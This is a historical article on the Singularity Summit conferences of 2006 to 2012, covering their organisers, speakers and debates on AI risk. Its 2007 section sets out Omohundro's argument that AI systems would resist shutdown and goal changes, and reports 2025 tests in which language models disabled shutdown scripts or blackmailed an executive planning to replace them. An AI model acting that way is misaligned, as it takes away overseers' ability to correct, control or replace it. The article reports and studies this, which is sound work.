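# The Singularity Summit conferences, 2006 to 2012

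## What the summits were and who ran them

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and other technologies that might transform human life. It ran once a year in the United States from 2006 to 2012. The name refers to the singularity, a supposed turning point in history caused by technology, usually by smarter-than-human intelligence, though speakers used the word in several incompatible senses. The speakers included AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers, investors, novelists and, in 2010, a magician. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned about dangerous AI, ran the conferences. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

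The first summit was a single Saturday at Stanford University, free to anyone who reserved a seat. The news release, posted by Yudkowsky (2006) as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists thirteen speakers. The next year the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson (2007), announced seventeen speakers over two days, at $50 a seat, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. A prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, *SIAI* (2011), wrongly dates the first fees to 2008. The 2008 summit went back to one day but had 21 people on the program, according to the announcement *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). From 2009 every summit lasted a weekend, and Forbes (2009) reported that a ticket that year cost $498. The institute's page on the series, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, gives the usual size as about 25 speakers over two days.

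| Year | Dates | City | Venue | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford, California | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | One day, free |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | San Francisco | Palace of Fine Arts | Two days, paid |
| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose, California | Montgomery Theater | One day, paid |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York | Kaufmann Hall, 92nd Street Y | Two days, paid |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco | Hyatt Regency | Two days, paid |
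| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | 92nd Street Y | Two days, paid |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco | Masonic Center | Two days, paid |

The programme grew faster than the audience. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, put attendance at the second summit at about 600. Forbes counted more than 800 people in 2009. For 2011, Helm (2011), in *$100 off for Less Wrong*, promised over 700, and MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives over 600 for the last summit. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) puts attendance at about 1,000 a year, higher than any of these figures.

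### The Singularity Institute

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about language, information and intelligence in people and machines, was the official host of the first summit, and the institute was one of six co-sponsors. When the longevity site Fight Aging! described the institute as the principal force behind the event, Emerson emailed to say that this was only partly accurate. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* includes the correction that it was "a Stanford event". By the following summer the institute was the organiser outright, and Emerson was telling the press, "I have created the summit."

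Later accounts of the founding differ slightly. The 2008 announcement credits Emerson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The institute's page, which dates from after Emerson left, lists the founders as Kurzweil, Thiel and the institute itself. The accounts are compatible, since Emerson was running the institute in 2006. Kurzweil was the keynote speaker that year, and his website and Thiel's hedge fund were among the co-sponsors.

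The institute was almost six years old at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, had founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its tax returns gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it began as a project to build self-improving AI, which it later became known for warning about. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, would not necessarily follow human morality. If he was right, somebody had to work out how to make such a mind safe before building it.

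Very few people were working on that problem, and the institute had almost no money. *SIAI* reports, based on tax filings, that it had about $32,450 in hand at the end of 2004. The institute had launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That year, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that the organisation needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". Emerson became executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more programmers and rich technologists. It was still small in February 2011, after five summits, when its staff listed four full-time employees to GiveWell (2011), a group that evaluates charities.

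### What the institute was worried about

AI programs in 2005 did narrow jobs. That year a Stanford team won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a $2 million race for driverless vehicles, with a car that could only steer itself across a desert. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks people can. Nobody had built AGI, and people at the summits regularly argued about whether anyone soon would.

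The institute's case for concern starts from the fact that designing AI is one of the tasks people can do. In its 2011 plan, the institute argued that once machines surpass people at this task, they can improve their own intelligence, and each improvement would make them better at making the next. This could lead quickly to agents vastly more intelligent than any person. If those agents have "stable, beneficial goals", their arrival could do more good than anything before it. But Yudkowsky had concluded that high intelligence does not automatically bring good goals, so the designers would have to build them in while they could still correct the system.

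Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and also for research into building it. "Friendly" refers to the system's goals, so a polite chatbot with the wrong goals would not qualify. The institute used the term from its earliest days. The 2001 notice of its charity status, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, describes Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence".

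The risk at stake is existential, meaning that it threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Permanence sets such risks apart from other disasters, however large. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild. An AI with superhuman abilities and bad goals might kill everyone, or leave the survivors no say in anything. Bailey found people at the 2007 summit discussing whether such a machine would turn the whole Earth, including its inhabitants, into "computronium", a hypothetical material that does nothing but compute.

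Many people associated with the summits came from transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, disease and the size of the brain. The Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen had started in 2004, co-sponsored the first summit. The institute had itself sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. People who hope to live well beyond a normal human lifespan have an obvious interest in machines that might do centuries of medical research in a few years, though a transhumanist need not expect a singularity.

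### The people who recur

Ray Kurzweil was the summits' star speaker. He was an inventor, whose work included the flatbed scanner, and had published the best-selling *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Before the first summit, he told the press that computers would pass the Turing test (roughly, pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and that civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s. He is the only speaker who appears in all seven years of the institute's list of recordings. By 2009 he had also co-founded Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation backed by Google and NASA (McCabe, 2009, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*). Singularity University bought the summit in 2012.

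Peter Thiel had co-founded PayPal, was the first outside investor in Facebook and ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital. In the winter before the first summit he matched donations to the institute up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors. He moderated the first summit with Emerson and spoke at several later ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and research fellow, was 26 at the time of the first summit and supplied most of its ideas about AI risk. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality where many of the summits' strongest supporters and critics wrote.

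The other four mattered more as organizers than as speakers. Tyler Emerson, executive director from March 2004 to early 2009, chaired the early summits. Michael Vassar announced himself as the institute's president in February 2009, as Emerson was leaving, and stayed until 2012. Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, joined as an intern in September 2009 and uncovered an embezzlement two months later. She became chief operating officer the following April and was executive producer of the last three summits. Luke Muehlhauser went from intern to executive director between April and November 2011, and was in charge when the institute sold the summit and changed its own name.

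### Fear and celebration at one event

The organisers of the summits feared the advanced AI that many of their speakers and ticket buyers were looking forward to. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report from the 2012 summit, describes the speakers' vision of a future in which everyone lives forever, poverty and violence have ended, and human and machine intelligence fuse. A year earlier, the summit's host had described itself as the only organisation "dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence".

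The institute wanted the good future as much as the optimists on stage did, but it doubted that this future would arrive by default. Vassar said bluntly that either robots will kill you and everyone you love or you will live forever, a line that Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* used to introduce its coverage. Not everyone at the institute saw the danger in the same way. Ben Goertzel, its director of research from 2007 to 2010, was trying to build AGI, and his talk at the 2007 summit was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

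The audience was mixed too. In a comment on the announcement *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), one LessWrong reader remarked that many attendees did not think a singularity was imminent. That is one person's impression, but it fits what Todd Davies, the associate director of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, had said before the first summit. Davies said that some people were working to hasten the singularity and others thought it unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable", and he wanted both groups to attend.

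Over the seven years, the institute's stated purpose moved further from the mood at the summits. Until 2006, the institute stated in its tax returns that its purpose was to create a self-improving AI. From 2007 the stated purpose was to develop a "safe, stable" one, and in 2010 the institute added a broader aim, to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", according to Timelines.

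The institute's list of recordings includes nearly 150 talks and panels, with far more about brains, longevity, genomes and the growth of computing power than about making AI safe. Three have Friendly AI in the title, two by Yudkowsky (2007 and 2011) and one by the roboticist David Hanson (2010). Some talks covered AI safety without using that term in the title, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 talk on AI and existential risks. When the institute sold the series, one commentator, Joshua Fox, welcomed the news because the summit "was always off-topic" for the institute.

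The Singularity Institute had reasons to keep holding the summits anyway. In 2007, Emerson said that only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues, at a time when people still had the leverage to influence how advanced AI turned out. In 2011, the institute gave more practical reasons, writing that the summit spread the core message, raised funds and occasionally brought in a researcher.

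## 2006: the first summit at Stanford University

### Who organised it

In the weeks before the summit, Emerson played down his institute's part in it. His email to Fight Aging! called the Symbolic Systems Program the organiser and named only three co-sponsors, including the institute. The full list of six, in the news release that Yudkowsky posted, also included the design studio MINE and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. MIRI's later page lists the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders, and Stanford only as the location.

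People close to the preparations gave most of the credit to Emerson. In *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, offered him "advance kudos" for putting the summit together. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* reproduces a post from the day of the summit in which Kurzweil's publicist wrote that Emerson had "led this effort in conjunction with Kurzweil". Emerson said that Yudkowsky's work had helped to draw Thiel in.

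The accounts mostly differ over what makes someone a founder. Stanford supplied the hall, the web address and some academic respectability. Emerson did the organising, and Kurzweil and Thiel brought sponsorship and well-known names. Calling the summit a Stanford event was accurate enough and probably helped, since few people in 2006 had heard of the Singularity Institute.

Admission was free, and the auditorium had about 1,800 seats, according to the event listing by michaelroyames (2006). Reservations ran out, and a commenter on the listing said the organisers had just offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list who replied. Kurzweil's publicist reported "1,800+ seats filled, and another 1,000 on the wait list". Publicists have an incentive to round up, and many people who reserve seats at free events don't come, so 1,800 is best treated as the maximum attendance. But even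 two-thirds of that would be twice the roughly 600 people who came the next year, when the institute charged for tickets.

The talks ran from nine to five, as Emerson announced in Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006). The printed programme described the singularity as an "event horizon" beyond which "our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". The keynote speaker was Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for attaching dates to his predictions about the future.

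### A protest about who was missing

Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin complained that, judging by their statements on the summit's website, none of the speakers seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that he wanted somebody on stage to make the case for regulation and thought the summit would be weaker without it, though he did not try to prove that regulation was needed.

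Hibbard thought regulation would work only with a broad public movement behind it, like the consumer safety and environmental movements, and that treaties could cover intelligent weapons as they cover nuclear and chemical ones. Of the speakers, he thought Bostrom might favour regulation, but he knew of nothing Bostrom had written in support of regulating AI. Kurzweil supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but seemed pessimistic about rules for AI. The writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies, which Hibbard considered both shameful and politically impossible. He was harshest about Yudkowsky, whom he accused of contempt for any regulation and of planning to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react. This was a critic's reading of the institute's plan, and Hibbard thought the scenario very unlikely.

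Hibbard called James Hughes "the obvious choice" to fill the gap and asked if anyone could explain his absence. He also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader. The only reply he recorded came from Jeff Medina, who advised him to submit questions to the summit, and Hibbard sent in two messages. Hughes spoke at the 2007 summit, though nothing connects that invitation to Hibbard's protest. He gave a talk called "Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?" and joined Peterson and Yudkowsky in a discussion with Kurzweil.

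### Whether it was coming, and how fast

The organisers had given most of the speakers a question. They asked Kurzweil whether the singularity would be a hard or a soft takeoff, and how humans would stay in control. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps in days or months, while a soft takeoff is gradual.

Dick Lepre, a macroeconomics blogger who wrote about the day for Daily Kos, summarised Kurzweil's case in three parts. Brain scanning would improve enough for researchers to understand the brain's mechanisms in about 20 years. Computer chips would keep getting more powerful at the usual rate, without any exotic replacement for ordinary transistors. AI software would also keep improving. Together, these would produce a machine that thinks as well as a person and more than a billion times faster.

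The dates depend on exponential growth. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006) that January, Kurzweil said that information technology was doubling in power every year and would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years would multiply its power by only about 34 million. A billion takes about 30 doublings, so the rate of doubling would have to increase.

Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project to answer people who accepted the general picture but thought the dates were too early. The project was supposed to take 15 years. Halfway through, researchers had finished 1 per cent of the work, and they did the rest in about five more years. Lepre warned that he might have the numbers slightly wrong. One per cent is only seven doublings away from 100 per cent, so something that doubles every year gets there in under seven years, whereas a straight-line extrapolation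 from the halfway point would have predicted a project of 750 years.

The genome comparison illustrates exponential growth well but is a weaker argument about brains. Genome researchers knew what a finished genome was and could measure how much of it they had. In 2006, nobody could say what fraction of human intelligence AI had reached, or whether intelligence was a quantity that doubles.

Smooth curves like these suggest a soft takeoff, since machines would pass the human level on the same curve they were already following. Kurzweil was less optimistic about control than his reputation suggested. Hibbard quoted a passage from Kurzweil's recent book, which says that no purely technical safeguard can work because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Kurzweil took comfort in the idea that AI would live inside human bodies and brains, and so would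 "reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard replied that the values of some humans have brought much misery to others, and that giving a few of them radically greater intelligence would not help.

Kurzweil also made near-term forecasts, according to two reports of his talk quoted in Fight Aging!'s roundup. He predicted that by 2020 a $1,000 personal computer would have the power of a human brain. Whether that came true depends on how much computing a brain does, which is still disputed. He also predicted that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. That period ended in 2021, when a pandemic was shortening lives. By the late 2020s, he expected artificial blood cells that would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour.

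Douglas Hofstadter spoke next. He was a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how a self could arise from symbols that refer to themselves. He had followed Kurzweil's ideas since about 1999, and he called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario".

Part of Hofstadter's talk was mockery. Steve Jurvetson, an investor who was also on the programme, wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to attack the idea of uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. Hofstadter also criticised the mathematics. Enthusiasts speak of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the point where slow growth turns explosive, and he said that no such point exists. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so the last stretch of a chart looks like the start of explosive growth whatever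 year the chart ends. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the knee is obviously where the slope reaches 1, but that point moves if you measure time in months instead of years, or change the vertical scale.

According to a guest post at Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010), Hofstadter also raised the possibility that technological growth might follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from past data which curve growth is following.

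Some in the hall took Hofstadter's talk as a debunking. One audience member wrote on Hacker News that he "completely yet classily trashed" Kurzweil's talk. But Hofstadter also criticised his fellow scientists. According to a blogger's summary in *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality, but worried that mainstream science neither took the core ideas seriously nor produced serious arguments against them. This position was more uncomfortable than simple disbelief, because if the forecasts were nonsense, somebody competent should have been able to show why. Another blogger, who attended and wrote *Is the singularity near?*, thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

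Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and offered his robot car, Stanley, as an example of what AI could do. In 2004 no vehicle had completed even a tenth of the course in DARPA's desert race. In 2005 Stanley drove more than 130 miles through the Mojave. Three other vehicles finished close behind, and Thrun called the result "a victory for the field." The organisers had given the teams the route only two hours before the start.

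Going from under 10 per cent of the course to several finishers in a single year is evidence of fast progress, and better evidence than a curve, but only about driving in a desert with no traffic. The next race was set for November 2007, on city streets under California's traffic laws, and Thrun advised the people of Palo Alto to watch out. He later led Google's driverless car project.

### The dangers

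Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was asked to discuss whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks. Judging by the transcript in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he hardly addressed that question and spent most of his time explaining what existential risks are and why people ignore them, with AI as one of many risks he listed.

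He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk and a thinner ozone layer is a global one, but people can endure both. Ageing may kill everyone now alive, but later generations could still solve it. Existential risks are at the extreme of both measures because the harm is terminal and affects every future generation. The wars and plagues of the past were "mere ripples on the great sea of life" when measured against the whole future of humanity.

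Bostrom quoted estimates of the risk of such a disaster from the handful of people who had written books or papers on the subject. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 per cent over 500 years and the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 per cent over 100. Bostrom himself had said 25 per cent. He admitted that the numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He still called this a consensus that the risk was very high, but it was a loose one, since Leslie's figure, spread evenly over the 500 years, comes to about 7 per cent a century, a seventh of Rees's.

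Bostrom gave a sturdier argument for where to look. Humanity has survived asteroids, earthquakes and other natural hazards for at least 100,000 years, so they are unlikely to finish it off in the next hundred. New technologies have no such record. He divided the possible disasters into four kinds, with names that play on T. S. Eliot:

| Name | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
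| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Badly programmed superintelligence; nanotechnological weapons |
| Crunches | People survive but permanently lose the chance to become something greater | Resource depletion; a world government that halts progress |
| Shrieks | Only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable comes about | A flawed superintelligence; one uploaded person who takes over |
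| Whimpers | Civilisation flourishes and then slowly loses what it valued | Self-modification in small, attractive steps |

Bostrom found it easiest to imagine a badly programmed superintelligence killing people after a very rapid takeoff, but he said it could also be a threat after a slower one, so the gradual progress Kurzweil predicted would not guarantee safety.

To explain the neglect of existential risk, Bostrom described an experiment on scope neglect. Researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people will pay only $8 more to save a hundred times as many birds, it is not surprising that existential risk fails to attract funding. Bostrom told the philanthropists in the hall that, at least on a utilitarian view, even a tiny reduction in existential risk might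 be worth more than anything else they could do. He acknowledged that nobody really knew how to achieve one. His suggestions included more research, communities of scholars and policymakers, disease surveillance and work on Friendly AI. He did not suggest regulating AI, although Hibbard had seen him as the speaker most likely to do so.

Yudkowsky spoke about how one of Bostrom's bangs might come about. Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) summarises his talk from the video. He began by asking the audience to picture intelligence on a scale from the lowest life forms up to humans, with all people close together, instead of the usual scale from a dull person to a brilliant one. On that scale, the step from other apes to humans is small, yet it transformed the planet, and nothing marks the human level as a natural limit.

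Yudkowsky then described the feedback loop behind the institute's own case for concern, in which an AI rewrites its own source code. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky said such an explosion could reshape the universe more than everything people had done so far, and that his generation had a responsibility to shape it.

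The self-improvement loop alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each round of improvement makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, and the AI levels off. An explosion requires each gain to make possible another at least as large, even as the easy improvements run out. The argument depends on whether this holds for minds, which a thought experiment cannot settle.

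The word "shape" was also ambiguous. In the comments under the first Fight Aging! post, a reader named Kip Werking had asked why people who feared the singularity were working so hard to bring it about. He quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the plan now was to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if it was, to build it. He was not confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out well or that it would turn out badly, an answer he said he disliked.

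Emerson reasoned that somebody would probably build a self-improving AI one day, so it mattered who did it and how carefully. Werking agreed with the premise but asked why people shouldn't try to delay the outcome, even by a day, if it was likely to be dreadful. Emerson thanked him for the discussion and ended the exchange.

### Whether anyone should want it

Three other speakers took up related questions. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler considered whether tiny machines that build better machines could create their own feedback loop, in matter instead of software. Max More asked if wisdom would keep pace with intelligence. Peterson argued that people could already identify some conditions for a good outcome and need not give up on trying to bring one about.

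McKibben, an environmental writer, rejected the Singularity as a goal. He gave his talk, "Being good enough", from Maine, appearing as a life-size three-dimensional image. He said people should aim to live rather than to live forever. He pointed out that people were less happy than 50 years earlier, despite decades of growing wealth, and said that believers in technology had no answer except more.

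A blogger covering the event live called this a platitude and a straw man. The futurists the blogger knew cared as much about living now as about living forever, and a fall in happiness alongside economic growth does not prove that growth caused it. Kurzweil had replied similarly that day, agreeing that communities hold people together and saying he would like more time to enjoy them. McKibben's statistic is evidence against the view that more technology is sure to make people happier, but it doesn't show that an extra century of healthy life would be bad for them.

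Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist who later co-wrote a comic novel about the singularity, gave a talk called "Singularity or Dark Age?" The organisers had asked him whether technology would serve people or control them, a question that does not depend on superintelligence. He had already written about Kurzweil's ideas in *Thought Experiments* (2005), published in Asimov's Science Fiction, where he could not decide whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. In the version republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that it resembled a faith in which the pure who live right will survive to see the great day.

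The audience favored the critics. Lepre, who liked Kurzweil's vision, was "stunned" by how fearful the speakers and the audience were. Another sympathetic blogger, whom Fight Aging! quotes, wrote that the speakers with "the most reactionary views" got the biggest applause. Both accounts are fairly credible because neither writer wanted to report this. The San Francisco Chronicle had run a piece before the event. The crowd was mixed and rather nervous, which would have surprised anyone expecting a rally of believers.

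### What Hofstadter has said since

For some years after the summit, Hofstadter still hoped that AI would fail. In an interview excerpted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he would have been "extremely upset" if 30 years of research had come anywhere near human intelligence, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. In 2008 he said he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*. Some of his scepticism about the dates may have been wishful thinking.

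He gave it up publicly in 2023. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview, he told Amy Jo Kim that people who call the output of chatbots meaningless are wrong. He argued that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world, and that the words produced by systems such as ChatGPT now do this to a great extent, so they have some meaning. Meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the machines were. He still noticed their mistakes. ChatGPT had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1.

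The LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* collects the bleaker parts of the interview. Hofstadter had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, but now part of him said five years and part of him said 20. He compared the speed of events to a tidal wave. When the interviewer called one of his thoughts interesting, he answered: "I think it's terrifying. I hate it."

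Hofstadter's views changed less than it appears. He said in the same interview that he had never seen a reason why computers could not rival people in principle, but he no longer believed that the day was too far off to worry about. The post also presents evidence that he had voiced these fears in private for at least a decade. One contributor briefly wondered if the interview was a deepfake, because Hofstadter's article in the Atlantic a week earlier had sounded so different. In 2006 he had already told a full auditorium that scientists should stop ignoring the idea. He won over that audience as a sceptic, but he was never as calm about the idea as they may have thought.

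ChatGPT was direct evidence against one part of Hofstadter's theory of minds, the belief that thought needs loops. It astonished him that the networks behind it are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through them in only one direction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took this further in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026). He recalled that many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away thinking that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. But AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, he argued, and nobody had to build self-reference in, because the ability of these systems to talk about themselves came as a by-product.

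A defender of Hofstadter could reply that a chatbot does have a loop, because it writes one word at a time and reads everything it has written before choosing the next. Several people made this point in the comments on the LessWrong post. Aaronson calls this mere feedback and doesn't count it, and it is much simpler than the loops in the book.

Hofstadter was still pessimistic in June 2025, when he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a singularity was "very possible" and that he was very frightened. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. Around 1993 he wrote an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine descendants would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and he told Horgan he was wondering whether to change it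 again, to 2033.

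## 2007: AI researchers debate how machines might surpass people

The second summit, at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, covered AI itself more fully than any of the others. In his news release, Emerson asked how far off self-improving AI was and what its benefits and dangers might be. The speakers disagreed about when it would arrive and what it would do then, though few doubted that it would come eventually.

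They also had different ideas about how to build one. Bailey reported that most of the AI researchers rejected the idea that programmers could specify every detail of a mind. Marcos Guillen's company was simulating the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections. Sam Adams of IBM wanted to raise a machine like a child, and his Joshua Blue project aimed for the abilities of a three-year-old. Adams argued that such a machine would have to forget aggressively, because a learner that looks for patterns everywhere also picks up false ones, which he called superstitions. Ben Goertzel planned to release AI babies and pets into Second Life, an online virtual world, where users would teach them.

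Bailey wondered what would happen if one of these babies became superintelligent while it still had the moral stability of a teenage boy. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist on the institute's advisory board, had a worry that applied no matter how people raised the machine.

### Omohundro's argument about drives

Omohundro's company was trying to build self-improving AI. At the summit, Omohundro (2007) presented *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that economics could help people predict something about a self-improving system, even though a person who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's.

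Economists describe a rational agent by its preferences and its beliefs. A utility function gives each possible future a score for how much the agent values it, and a set of probabilities represents what the agent expects to happen. For each action *a*, the agent works out the expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible futures, P is the probability of each one given the action, and U is its score. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro admitted that this describes people poorly, but claimed that it would describe self-improving AI well, whatever design the programmers started from.

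Omohundro argued that irrationality wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using time and fuel without ending up better off. A bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money however the roulette wheel spins. Omohundro's theorem was that an agent with none of these weaknesses must act as if it maximises expected utility. A self-improving system that finds such a weakness in itself has a reason to remove it, so it should move towards this kind of rationality.

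Evolution removes only the mistakes that animals have had the chance to make. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's family car for a rival, attacked it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Shiny bumpers are too new for evolution to have corrected this mistake. A self-improving system could look for its mistakes before making them.

The last step in Omohundro's argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy. He derived four "drives" from this: the system will use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to reach its goal. He called the fourth drive creativity.

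His example was a chess program whose utility function counts the games it will win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the program wins ten games a day, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that its owners switch it off for good. On average, it would run for 100 days and win 1,000 games. If it can cut the daily risk to 0.1 per cent by spending one day tampering with the switch, it gives up ten wins and gains about 9,000. This incentive comes from the program's goal of winning games and its information about the switch, without anyone programming it to fear death.

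The program would resist changes to its goal for the same reason. If its owners turned it into a draughts program, it would win no more chess games, and by its present scoring that is as bad as being switched off. Omohundro expected such systems to copy their utility functions and store the copies securely. The program could also play more chess with more hardware, and most of the matter and energy in the universe is not on Earth, so eventually "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship".

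He did not think all of this was bad. Creativity might lead to music and poetry. A weak system might protect itself by scrambling its own energy supply in a way that only it could reverse, which would give a stronger system a reason to trade with it instead of conquering it. But he feared that the other three drives would together produce something that behaves like "an obsessive paranoid sociopath".

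Omohundro's 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", became the standard version of the argument. It drops creativity from the main list, makes self-improvement and rationality drives in their own right, and separates protecting the goal from protecting the machine. According to Omohundro's summary, the paper then covers self-protection and resources, and ends with how to design technology that leads to a good future. He also added a drive to avoid counterfeit utility. A chess program could rewrite its own win counter to show a billion, but that would not win any games, so a program that values winning has reason to guard the counter. He allowed exceptions to the rule that systems keep their goals. For example, a system might give itself a desire for costly revenge and let its rivals see the change, to make its threats credible.

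### Objections and tests

Omohundro conceded at the summit that the drives are only tendencies. A designer can write a goal that overrides them, though the system may then achieve less of its other aims. A chess program whose only goal is to win the current game has little reason to interfere with a switch that its owners will use tomorrow. He argued that a system with built-in limits would still be under pressure to get more resources whenever it could, but he gave no general proof, and the amount of pressure depends on how the limits work.

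The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It rules out inconsistency, but almost any behaviour is consistent with some utility function. Driving in circles round the Bay Area, for example, is rational for someone who enjoys it. The conclusion that a machine would guard its off switch also requires assuming that its goals concern the state of the world and extend reasonably far into the future. This assumption about what people will build is plausible, because a machine that pursues long-term goals in the world would be very useful, but it does not follow from the theorem.

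For years nobody could test any of this on a real system. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looks very much like the chess program's behaviour. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the models they tested stopped resisting once they were told clearly that shutting down mattered more than finishing. Palisade then tried clearer wording and still saw some resistance from o3 and from xAI's Grok 4.

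The same year, Anthropic tested 16 models in an invented company. In one scenario, an executive planned to replace the AI, and most of the models tried to blackmail the executive in at least some runs. The highest rate was 96 per cent. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options.

These experiments support Omohundro's conclusion more than his reasoning. The models were not rewriting themselves to remove inconsistencies. They had learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who fight to stay alive, and from training that rewarded them for finishing tasks. That training is closer to the case of the chess program, where staying switched on is a way to get the job done.

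### Whose values, and how soon

Omohundro's remedy was to choose the utility function very carefully, and he thought people without technical training should help. He compared this to how America's founders decided which rights they wanted and then designed a constitution to secure them. He also admired Bhutan for measuring Gross National Happiness.

In his talk "The Challenge of Friendly AI", Yudkowsky was less optimistic about choosing an AI's values from a list. He asked the audience which values the ancient Greeks would have put into an AI. A machine with those values would presumably have prevented the abolition of slavery and the granting of rights to women. People today have no guarantee that their own values will look any better in two thousand years. Omohundro's argument makes the problem worse, because a machine that protects its original goals would also protect the mistakes in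 them.

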